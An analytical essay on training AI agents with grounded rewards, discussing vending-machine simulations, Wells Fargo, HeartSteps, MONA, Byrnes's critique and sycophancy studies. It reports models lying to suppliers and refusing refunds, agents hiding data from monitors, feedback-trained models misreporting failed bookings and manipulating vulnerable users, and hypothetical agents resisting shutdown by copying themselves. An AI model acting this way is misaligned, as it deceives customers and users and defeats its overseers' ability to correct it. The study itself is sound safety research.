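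Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 had a record of deception, so some of that difference may be due to Opus 4.8 telling the truth. Andon Labs does not separate the effect of lying from that of better haggling.

Dishonesty didn't guarantee success either. Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score for a model running a machine alone, at $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, did lie to suppliers and made $14,428. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. It made $9,235, nearly $2,000 less than Opus 5, but averages for single models can be off by that much.

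There is no clear sign that the more honest models earn less, because the differences in skill between models are too large to isolate the effect of honesty. Within a single run, however, lying often increased profit immediately. In one, Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 a can and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of each can by about a quarter.

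That second comparison matters more for an agent trained on profit, because training compares one model's attempts with each other rather than comparing Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra. It strengthens whatever the more profitable attempts had in common. If the invented quote saves 35 cents a can and nobody checks it, training will reinforce inventing quotes, even though a more skilful negotiator could have got the same price honestly. A fairer test of how much profit honesty costs would be to run the same model many times against the same suppliers, with and without a strict instruction to tell the truth.

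### Simulated customers and real ones

Fable 5 justified skipping a refund by saying that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". People do things in video games that they wouldn't do in real life, and these models might likewise treat real customers and suppliers better. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, replied that nobody has established whether AI models can tell a simulation from reality as reliably as people can. A model that can usually tell the difference could still sometimes cheat a real customer because it mistook them for a simulated one.

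Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The video game comparison doesn't explain this refusal, since no real insurer would have lost anything. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model may avoid what is easy to detect more than what is harmful, since a pricing agreement or an exaggerated quote is harder to catch than fraud. A simpler possibility is that its training included more warnings about fraud than about haggling.

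Real vending machines run by AI agents have shown little sign of ruthlessness so far. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) quotes its instructions, under which it was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. Another Claude-run machine, at the *Wall Street Journal*, ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and ended in financial ruin. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Customers there could chat with the agents, and many probably enjoyed testing them.

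That evidence is already dated, because the models were much weaker than those of 2026 and their main problem was being too easy to exploit. The behavior of a model that gives away its stock under mild pressure doesn't show how a shrewder model would treat people when it has an advantage over them.

If a company trained an agent on profit, it might not matter whether the model could recognise a simulation. Much of the training would probably take place in simulated markets, where mistakes lose no real money. Lying to a simulated supplier would still earn reward, and training would strengthen the habit whatever justification the model gave. The company would then use the same network to deal with real suppliers. Anthropic's experiments on cheating in coding tasks give some reason to expect the habit to carry over, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other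 settings.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff quotas for selling accounts, cards and other products. Its managers believed that customers with more products were more profitable, and they reported the average number of products per household to investors. Staff who missed their quotas could lose their jobs, and those who met them could earn bonuses. Many staff opened accounts that customers had not requested. Some moved customers' money into new accounts without permission, and others invented email addresses to sign customers up for online banking.

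In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million. Other authorities brought the total to $185 million. The regulator's order gives the following figures, which come from the bank's own analysis of accounts from 2011 to 2015:

| | Deposit accounts | Credit card accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly opened without permission | 1,534,280 | 565,443 |
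| Number that led to fees | About 85,000 | About 14,000 |
| Total fees | About $2 million | $403,145 |

The bank later raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts over a longer period. In a $3 billion settlement with federal authorities in 2020, it admitted that it had also damaged some customers' credit ratings.

A defender of profit as a reward could reasonably object that the bank rewarded sales rather than profit. Opening an account without the customer's knowledge is measurement tampering, because it makes the sales figure false. The accounts brought in only $2.4 million in fees, which was trivial for a bank of that size. If being caught meant a fine of $185 million, opening them for the fees alone would have lost money on average once the chance of being caught exceeded about 1.3%. Branches rewarded for profit would have had no reason to open most of the fake accounts.

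It wouldn't have prevented them all, though, because some did bring in fees, and the fines came only after years of apparently healthy results. A profit figure for 2012 left out both the harm to customers and the penalty the bank would eventually pay for it. Branch managers also had no reason to care about a fine that would fall on shareholders.

The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over this between 2011 and 2016, from a branch workforce of roughly 100,000. Presumably some of the others met their quotas honestly, and some would rather miss a bonus than forge a signature. A bank that used the same AI agent in every branch wouldn't have that variety, because all the copies would run on the same neural network. If one learned in training to open accounts that nobody had asked for, the rest would do it too.

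## What long horizons add

A longer horizon makes an agent take more consequences into account, but it also makes slow, elaborate schemes worthwhile. If Wells Fargo had looked only one quarter ahead, it would have had no reason to worry about the fines for its fake accounts. Looking ten years ahead would have given it a reason, but might also have led it to put more effort into hiding the accounts.

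### Which plans become worthwhile

Suppose the fitness assistant can gain control over the watch's readings. Setting this up costs it 1 point today and brings 0.2 extra points a day from day 20 onwards. With a daily discount factor of γ, those extra points are worth

0.2 × γ²⁰ ÷ (1 − γ)

today. If γ is 0.9, that comes to about 0.24, so paying 1 point for it would be a loss. If γ is 0.99, it comes to about 16, and the assistant does well to pay.

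Honest plans follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a training programme tires the user at first, costing the assistant 0.1 points a day for sixty days, and then brings 0.2 extra points a day. After subtracting the costs, the two plans are worth this much:

| Discount factor | Horizon | Controlling the watch | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.97 | 33 days | 2.6 | −1.7 |
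| 0.99 | 100 days | 15.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 195 | 183 |

With a discount factor of 0.97, the assistant would tamper with the watch but not train its user. Other numbers could reverse that result. The discount factor weights rewards only by when they arrive, so it can't separate an honest investment from a dishonest one.

Inspections can reduce the value of tampering without reducing the value of the training programme, which an inspector would leave alone. Suppose the designers have a 10% chance each day of finding and undoing the assistant's control over the watch. Even with γ at 0.99, the extra points are then worth only about 0.18. The chance of discovery works like a much lower discount factor that applies only to tampering. This depends on the inspectors recognising tampering when they see it.

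### HeartSteps and the cost of prompting

Short horizons also cause problems, because an agent can do harm that shows up only after it has collected its reward. One example is HeartSteps, a phone app that researchers built to get inactive adults to walk more. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe the second version, which they designed for a 90-day trial with people with slightly high blood pressure. Five times a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to suggest a walk. Its reward was based on the number of steps the user's Fitbit recorded over the next 30 minutes.

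A suggestion to be active tends to raise a user's step count for the next half hour, so an algorithm that looks no further ahead will send too many, and users will tire of them. In the first version of HeartSteps, 37 adults received suggestions at random for six weeks, and the suggestions had less and less effect as the study went on.

Liao and colleagues explain why a longer horizon, the obvious remedy, would have worked badly. A wristband counts some hand movements as steps, and each user provides only 450 decisions in 90 days. A discount factor close to 1 makes learning from noisy data slow, and users may give up on the app before it improves.

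They instead gave the algorithm a running measure of how much it had recently bothered the user, which they called the dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a suggestion.

A suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. The algorithm uses the earlier study and the user's own data to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce later steps at the current dosage. As a simplified example, if a suggestion would add 60 steps now and reduce later steps by 40, the algorithm will probably send it. After a week of heavy prompting, the reduction might be 80, and the algorithm will usually not send it. It always keeps the probability of sending between 10% and 80% so that it keeps learning about both choices.

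This let an algorithm with a short-term reward account for a delayed harm, but only because the researchers already knew which harm to expect and had data on it. If the walks had been slowly damaging someone's knee, the dosage would not have reflected it.

A much larger trial handled the problem by fixing the number of messages. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and sent most of them one message a day. In one group, an algorithm chose the message's theme and time of day, and its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours. The reward didn't include later effects, but the algorithm couldn't send extra messages.

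After a month, 7,711 users had enough data, about 2,000 of them in the algorithm's group. That group had increased its walking by 296 steps a day more than people who got no messages, and by 218 more than people who got random ones. In the second month the differences were 210 and 147 steps, and the 147 could be due to chance. Users may have been tiring of the messages, though a separate analysis found no clear downward trend in the algorithm's advantage. People who got no messages were the most likely to withdraw, so the messages don't seem to have driven users away. The short-term reward was somewhat effective here, but the design also limited the harm the agent could do.

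### Predicting the long term from the short term

Online platforms face the same problem on a bigger scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms care about results over quarters and years, but most of their experiments last a few weeks at most. Some therefore use a *surrogate index*, a prediction of a long-term outcome from several early measurements.

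A video service, for example, could use last year's customers to fit a formula that predicts, from their first two weeks of viewing, whether they were still subscribing a year later. It could then test a new home page on a random half of its customers for two weeks, apply the formula to everyone, and compare the average predictions for the two halves. The difference is its estimate of the new page's effect on subscriptions a year from now.

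*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two assumptions this requires besides a properly randomised experiment. The first is *surrogacy*, Prentice's condition that the early measurements account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The second is *comparability*, which means the early measurements predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old data.

The index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing treatments to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions at Netflix based on the index with decisions based on two months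 of results. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant benefit after two months. The index identified 65% of all the changes that showed such a benefit.

The experts at the workshop also thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. But they knew of exceptions, especially involving content quality. Facebook once switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. A month later, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. Two years later, they were less active than everyone else. An agent with a one-month reward would have switched the filters off permanently.

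Optimisation can break both assumptions behind the index. Suppose past users who came back on day 7 were 30 percentage points more likely to be active on day 60. An agent then sends everyone a notification on day 7, and the share who come back rises from 40% to 60%, so the index goes up by 6 percentage points. But coming back on day 7 used to be a sign that people liked the service, and now it is partly an effect of the notification. One of the workshop's participants gave almost this example, calling it "metric gaming".

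Even without gaming, early and late activity can be correlated because some people have more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes make the surrogate index overstate long-term benefits, and that a change can raise early engagement while more people eventually leave.

The experts' reassurance about reversals therefore applies less to a reinforcement learning agent. They were describing changes that product teams had thought of, usually with some idea of why users would like them. An agent that tries many thousands of variations and keeps those with the highest index will favour the ones for which the index is wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, including as a check on the index.

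### Carbon dioxide as a reward

In Silver and Sutton's climate example, even a long-term experiment would help little. Adding one part per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere takes about 7.8 billion tonnes. Suppose an agent cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes a year, about as much as a large coal-fired power station emits. That lowers the yearly rise in concentration by at most 0.0013 ppm, and by about half that once the oceans and plants have adjusted.

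The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air currently rises by around 2.5 ppm a year, but the rise can differ by as much as 1 ppm from one year to the next, partly because El Niño dries out tropical forests. The agent's contribution is roughly a thousandth of this variation. The pandemic cut global fossil fuel emissions by about 5% in 2020, but scientists couldn't detect the effect in the main atmospheric record, from Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

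The concentration also swings by several ppm with the seasons, falling each northern summer as plants grow. A naive monthly reward would therefore reinforce whatever the agent did in July. Seasonal swings are regular enough to subtract, but there is no way to observe what would have happened without the agent. If a recession cut emissions in the same year, the agent would be rewarded for that too.

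Many useful climate projects take decades to have an effect. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, a reward twenty years away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. At 0.9999, it counts for almost half. But the agent must then connect today's action to a measurement 7,300 days later, after millions of other people and events have affected it.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a science agent would study observations over a long period, build simulations and propose experiments. This is more plausible than learning from the carbon dioxide concentration by trial and error, but the agent would then rely mostly on its simulations to decide which actions deserve credit. It could also use a more local measurement, such as the emissions from one factory's chimney. These respond immediately to changes at the factory and can be attributed to it, though using them brings back the baseline problem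 of carbon credits.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get long-term plans from an agent without training it on long-term results. All of them worked at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method works like this:

1. The designers divide the task into steps small enough for an overseer to judge. The overseer can be a person or a model.
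2. The agent takes one step.
3. The overseer scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
4. Training reinforces the step according to this score plus any reward the step earned immediately. Later rewards have no effect on it.

In symbols, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

as if the discount factor were 0. In the earlier example, taking control of the watch costs a point today. An overseer who sees no use in it gives it no approval, so training discourages it, even if the overseer never realises that it is a step towards tampering. The training programme also costs points today, but an overseer who knows about exercise can approve of it. MONA can therefore separate the two plans where a discount factor couldn't.

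Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings that each allowed a *multi-step* hack, in which an early action sets up a later reward. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

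In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide it in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher who spent nearly all her income favourably, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little to spare. The monitor rarely flagged these summaries. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

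The third setting was a small grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, but the agent can push a block in front of the camera and then score twice. Short-sighted agents didn't do this, but the hack became more likely as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of inaccuracy, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

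These results support the idea more than its use on a real assistant. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that simply lists the answers the tests expect, and the agent still has a reason to impress the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model might carry out a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to this training.

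The little follow-up work that exists looks at where the approval comes from. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, re-examined the released data for a neural network version of the camera game. In those data, ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of games, while agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never hacked and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. His best agent didn't hack either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained his agents for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, so they may not have learned enough to hack or to do the task.

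### What a short horizon gives up

In MONA, approval is deliberately based on a judgment made before the results are known, because Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, they based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of a model finished the job. The agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary.

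Silver and Sutton wanted grounded rewards so that agents could find strategies that their raters undervalue. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA won't learn such strategies. For example, they think it would have had great difficulty finding the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

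They point out, however, that the reward in Go is exactly what people want. When a reward is flawed, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is a brilliant discovery or a way of exploiting the flaw. They also think the drawback is smaller than it looks. Judging a plan is easier than inventing it, so an agent can do much better than its overseer could alone. The overseer can also take months over a judgement, or hand it to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But people betting on the agent's reward might foresee a hack and bet that it will succeed, which would raise the approval it gets.

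Farquhar and colleagues would use MONA only for agents whose strategies people can't follow, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they expect developers to catch and correct most hacks.

The better choice seems to depend on how good the measurement is. If a materials agent's best alloys are tested in a laboratory, a strange idea that fails wastes only a sample, so there is little reason to rule out strange ideas. But if a health assistant's plan raises the score on a patient's watch in a way no doctor can explain, the plan is at least as likely to rely on a sedative as to be a breakthrough. The assistant can still learn from real-world outcomes through an overseer who has read the clinical trials. This is slower than learning directly from the watch, but the assistant has had no chance to influence a trial that someone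 else ran.

### Whether physical experience is a natural brake

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods. They also suggest some reassurance, which is that learning from the physical world takes time and may therefore provide "a natural brake" on the pace at which AI improves itself. For example, even a drug that AI helped to design needs lengthy trials.

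This is right for slow physical outcomes. A company can speed up some learning by collecting data from many people at once, and the Fitbit trial collected in one day as much experience as a single user would provide in about 37 years. But even with a million users, a company can't observe the effects of five years of treatment in less than five years.

The claim is weaker for self-improvement, much of which consists of writing software and running experiments on computers. AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs without waiting for any physical process. Jackson and colleagues already retrain Composer about every five hours. They expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks, but still to arrive every few hours instead of every hour.

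Even in medicine, slow outcomes delay only some of the learning. An assistant could learn to lower heart rates with a drug years before a trial like SIGNIFY showed whether that did any good. The longer the real outcome takes, the more tempting it is to reward a surrogate or train in a simulator. The delay also gives people time to correct a bad reward, though Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent would plan around their attempts. A model updated every five hours would have gone through about 3,500 updates during Facebook's two-year experiment, and the figures would have looked good for at least the first month.

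## Correcting the reward through user feedback

Silver and Sutton propose that users report how satisfied they are while the agent learns, and that these reports gradually change the reward, so it doesn't have to be perfect at the start. A fitness assistant with a bad reward formula would annoy its user, whose feedback would then improve the formula. This works for some mistakes, but satisfaction is itself a proxy, and an agent can raise it without helping the user.

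### Two levels of optimisation

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme as *bi-level optimisation*, which means one optimisation problem inside another. Write w for the adjustable numbers in the reward network, such as the points it gives for each hour of sleep. At the lower level, the agent looks for the best policy under the current reward:

π(w) = the policy with the highest expected return under the reward w.

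At the upper level, a second process adjusts the reward:

choose w to maximise the user's satisfaction with π(w).

Suppose the assistant starts with the simple points formula and learns that it can persuade its user to take a 5,000-step walk late every evening, which shortens the user's sleep by an hour and a half. Each walk adds 5 points and the lost sleep subtracts 1.5, so the assistant keeps suggesting walks. After a week the user is exhausted and rates the assistant 3 out of 10, down from 8.

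The clearest change before the user's low rating was the lost sleep, so the upper level raises the reward for sleep from one point an hour to four. A late walk then gains 5 points and loses 6, so the assistant stops suggesting it or moves it to the afternoon, and the user's rating recovers. The correction didn't have to be precise, because any value above about 3.3 points an hour would have worked.

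The network had to attribute the low rating to the right signal. The user's steps also went up that week, and a slightly different network might have attributed the rating to walking. This is manageable with three signals, but Byrnes, in his critique of the proposal, imagines a network with a hundred. A user who gives one rating a week would need almost two years to provide a hundred ratings, one for each number to adjust. A company could pool the ratings of many users, but the result would suit a typical user better than an unusual one.

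Silver and Sutton present the small amount of feedback as an advantage, since a little human data could guide a lot of autonomous learning. But with so little feedback, the agent also makes many decisions between corrections.

They believe that people can "often" correct bad reward functions step by step in this way. In their example, an agent is told to make paperclips, but its reward would change at signs of human concern, before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising each other's goals, and don't promise perfect alignment in either case. Silver was also cautious on a Google DeepMind podcast, where he said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" (quoted by Byrnes).

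The comparison with human goal-setting omits how people learn that a goal needs revising. Chicago's school system found altered answer sheets by retesting the pupils, and Cursor noticed Composer's needless questions by monitoring its edits. Neither relied on anyone's satisfaction. If the fitness assistant gets its user to take ivabradine, the user's heart rate falls by ten beats per minute and the user probably feels fine. The rating therefore stays at 8, and the reward for a low heart rate is not corrected.

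### Who is trying to raise the rating

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could instead be seen as the agent's one true reward, with the formula for heart rate, sleep and steps as an internal aid to earning it. Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are equivalent. If feedback is the reward, the agent gains by getting the user to report more satisfaction, by any means. In the two-level version, the agent is rewarded only for heart rate, sleep and steps, and only the upper level optimizes for satisfaction.

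That separation protects the user less than it seems to. Suppose one setting of the network produces an assistant that makes its user fitter, and another produces an assistant that often compliments its user. The upper level keeps the setting whose assistant gets better ratings, so it can select for flattery even though no assistant tried to raise its rating.

### Byrnes's argument

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the plan would fail badly with a sufficiently powerful agent. His argument depends on an assumption about motives.

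Byrnes first claims that an agent could exploit every reward function of the proposed kind. Besides the shaken step counter and the forced exercise, he imagines a user who asks to learn Spanish over five years. An agent could prepare by copying itself and acquiring money around the world in case it proved useful, or it could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Adding human distress to the formula doesn't help, because an agent could force people to show less of it. Byrnes invites anyone to write down a reward function and promises to explain how an agent would game it.

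He then argues that choosing among such functions would not solve the problem. He pictures the upper level as a small learning system inside the reward function, with a "good" button and a "bad" button for the user. The system can set the hundred numbers to any values, but if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, it cannot find a safe one. He calls the range of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Silver and Sutton's description is vague, and Byrnes admits that he may have misread it.

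Researchers already correct rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points while its boat was on fire. Designers can respond to such behavior by adding waypoints to the course. Byrnes thinks this method works now and will keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off or edited as another obstacle. It might hide what it is doing until it has copied itself somewhere its designers can't reach. The method would then keep producing better products until it stopped working.

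All this assumes an agent that doesn't care about people. Byrnes thinks that most people are kind partly because of innate social drives, and that today's language models get their kindness mostly from the human writing they learn to predict. An agent that learned nearly everything from rewards would have neither source. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), published in 2026, an imaginary optimist objects that Byrnes can't just declare ruthlessness the default and leave everyone else to disprove it. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the 2025 essay, which is better at explaining why the usual reasons for expecting kindness wouldn't hold than at showing what such an agent would do.

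### Replies and objections

By 25 April 2025, Sutton and Byrnes had exchanged replies on X. Sutton has also questioned the fear of AI in talks, including one, quoted by Byrnes, in which he asked whether AIs were threatening anyone and pointed out that "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replied that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also makes confident predictions about AIs that don't exist yet, by reasoning about how their algorithms would work. In Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton called the fear "exaggerated" and said that people and organisations who benefit from it were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). None of these remarks identifies a reward function that would withstand Byrnes's challenge.

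In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one commenter objected that human feedback would easily prevent the forced exercise. Early in training, an agent is too weak to force anyone to do anything, so any attempt would earn bad feedback and the agent would learn not to try. The commenter thought the agent was more likely to learn some complicated stand-in for reward, which would lead it badly astray in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answered that a capable learner revises its early lessons. For example, a chess program first learns that losing its queen is bad and later learns when to sacrifice it. The commenter also suggested that Byrnes could have used a subtler example of gaming, in which an agent produces work that people think is good, such as a convincing safety proposal that it doesn't expect to succeed.

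Another commenter argued that companies would have to solve the problem to make money. If AIs doing research kept writing papers that looked right and code that didn't work, progress in AI would stall until someone fixed their rewards. Byrnes replied that a crude fix would be enough for business. An owner could give an agent its reward only after a billion dollars had arrived in the bank and the owner had spent time checking how it was earned. This would work until the agent was able to seize the reward. It wouldn't work for research on AI safety, he added, because experts there can't agree on which answers are right.

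A third commenter said someone sympathetic to Silver might argue that the problem is real and the sketch isn't a full solution, but that researchers will have time to improve it before AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes agreed that timing matters and added that nobody knows whether the problem has a practical solution.

Byrnes himself expected trial and error to keep fixing systems like OpenAI's o3. He thought o3's dishonesty reflected a minor flaw in training that companies would correct "in the very near future". So far, that looks too optimistic. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, deception was absent from one Anthropic model in 2026 but returned in the next. A company can suppress a behavior in one model without removing its cause.

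### Which premises evidence could settle

The claim that every reward can be exploited is partly mathematical. Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any simplified reward, some change of policy increases the reward while making outcomes worse. Whether training would find such a change, and how much harm it would do, are empirical questions whose answers depend on what the agent can do.

The snake-pit step isn't empirical. Choosing among reward formulas can help unless all of them are catastrophic. Adding points for sleep left the fitness formula exploitable, but the user still slept better. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on the agent being capable enough to exploit any formula with catastrophic results. For weaker agents, his second step is too strong.

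The assumption about motives and the prediction that agents will plan around repairs are both empirical claims, but experiments on weak agents can't fully test them. An agent that successfully hid its intentions would look well-behaved. Less capable agents would probably try this first and fail, which would give some warning, but Byrnes worries that developers would train away the visible signs and believe they had solved the problem.

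Companies have already trained models on user feedback, and the results are evidence about a less obvious kind of gaming, in which a model produces what people think is good. These results don't depend on any agent plotting against its designers.

### The GPT-4o update

In the same month as Silver and Sutton's essay and Byrnes's reply, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model agreed with almost everything, and they posted screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and, in one case, a decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

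OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. The company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

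The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought the changes had each looked beneficial alone but did harm together, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons.

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model shows how user satisfaction can fail as a check. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model with a small share of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The model also did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. In the fitness example, a falling rating exposed the bad formula, but here the ratings were part of the problem. A public outcry and OpenAI's own staff looking at the answers exposed it.

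Silver and Sutton could object that a thumbs-up was the wrong kind of feedback. Most people press it after reading an answer but before acting on it, so they are judging the answer before they know its results. Someone who had put money into the absurd business idea would have rated the advice differently a year later.

In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to recommend products. When raters judged the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but left the shoppers worse off, because the models learned to make unsuitable products sound suitable. When raters first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, the models gave more honest advice and the shoppers did better. Delaying the rating therefore removes some errors, but only if the user can see what went wrong by the time they give it.

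### Training on simulated users

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns directly from user ratings, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their main model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, the simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of what earned high ratings and less of what earned low ones.

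In one setting, the model made bookings for users with a tool that sometimes failed, and it learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. The user gave a good rating at the end of the conversation and would have discovered the failure only on arriving at the restaurant. In other settings, the model talked to people about their troubles and learned to encourage whatever they were tempted to do. For example, it told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week at work.

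Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users responsive to such tactics. The model learned to recognise those users from what they said and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find. A reviewer who read fifty random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. If manipulation raised the vulnerable users' ratings from 5 to 10, the average across all users would rise by only 0.1, even though 2% of ten million users is 200,000 people.

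The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both remedies helped in some settings, but in others the model switched to subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the trained models' manipulation.

The experiments used simulated users and settings chosen because manipulation would be rewarded in them, so they don't measure how often it would arise in a real product. Real people may be harder to manipulate than a language model instructed to be gullible. The GPT-4o update suggests that the basic tendency also appears with real people, though the updated model flattered everybody rather than deceiving selected users.

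Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in an October 2025 preprint that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. An upper level that maximised their satisfaction would therefore select the sycophantic model.

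### When the agent changes what the user wants

In the cases so far, users had fixed preferences, but their ratings expressed them badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) examines a harder case, in which the agent's behaviour changes users' preferences.

Suppose someone starts using the fitness assistant in January because she wants to run with her friends. The assistant can help her join a running club, or it can gradually interest her in keeping up a daily streak of steps. After a year of streaks, she cares about streaks. The ratings that she would give, out of 10, look like this:

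| | Judged by her preferences in January | Judged by her preferences after a year of streaks |
|---|---|---|
| A year with the running club | 8 | 4 |
| A year of daily streaks | 3 | 9 |

If she joins the club, her preferences stay the same and she rates it 8. If she takes up streaks, she rates them 9. An assistant that aims for the highest rating in December should therefore choose streaks, although she would have hated the idea in January. Nobody has deceived her, and her rating is sincere. It also counts as grounded, because she is rating a consequence that has already happened.

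Carroll and colleagues represent this by making the user's reward function part of the changing world. In simplified form, the agent's total is

R₁(what happens on day 1) + R₂(what happens on day 2) + …

where each R is what the user values on that day, and the agent's actions affect which R comes next. It can then raise the total by making the world suit the user or by making the user easier to please.

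Judging everything by her preferences in January would avoid this problem, but it would also penalize changes that most people would call a success. For example, someone who has never exercised might rate a year of running at 2 beforehand and 9 afterwards. We can't tell this change from the streaks by the ratings alone. Silver and Sutton's argument for long horizons relies on such changes, in which a user dislikes something at first and is later glad of it.

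The agent could instead be allowed to do only what the user would approve of both before and after their preferences change. That rules out the streaks, but also the running. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the agent should aim for. They find that each one either gives the agent a reason to influence users in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be very useful. Short-horizon training gives the agent less reason to plan changes to what users want, but it can still reinforce a message that has that effect immediately.

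Their paper doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. Human teachers and doctors also change what people want, and people can usually tell a good teacher from a cult leader by looking at how the change came about and whether the person could have refused. But a satisfaction score doesn't contain either piece of information.

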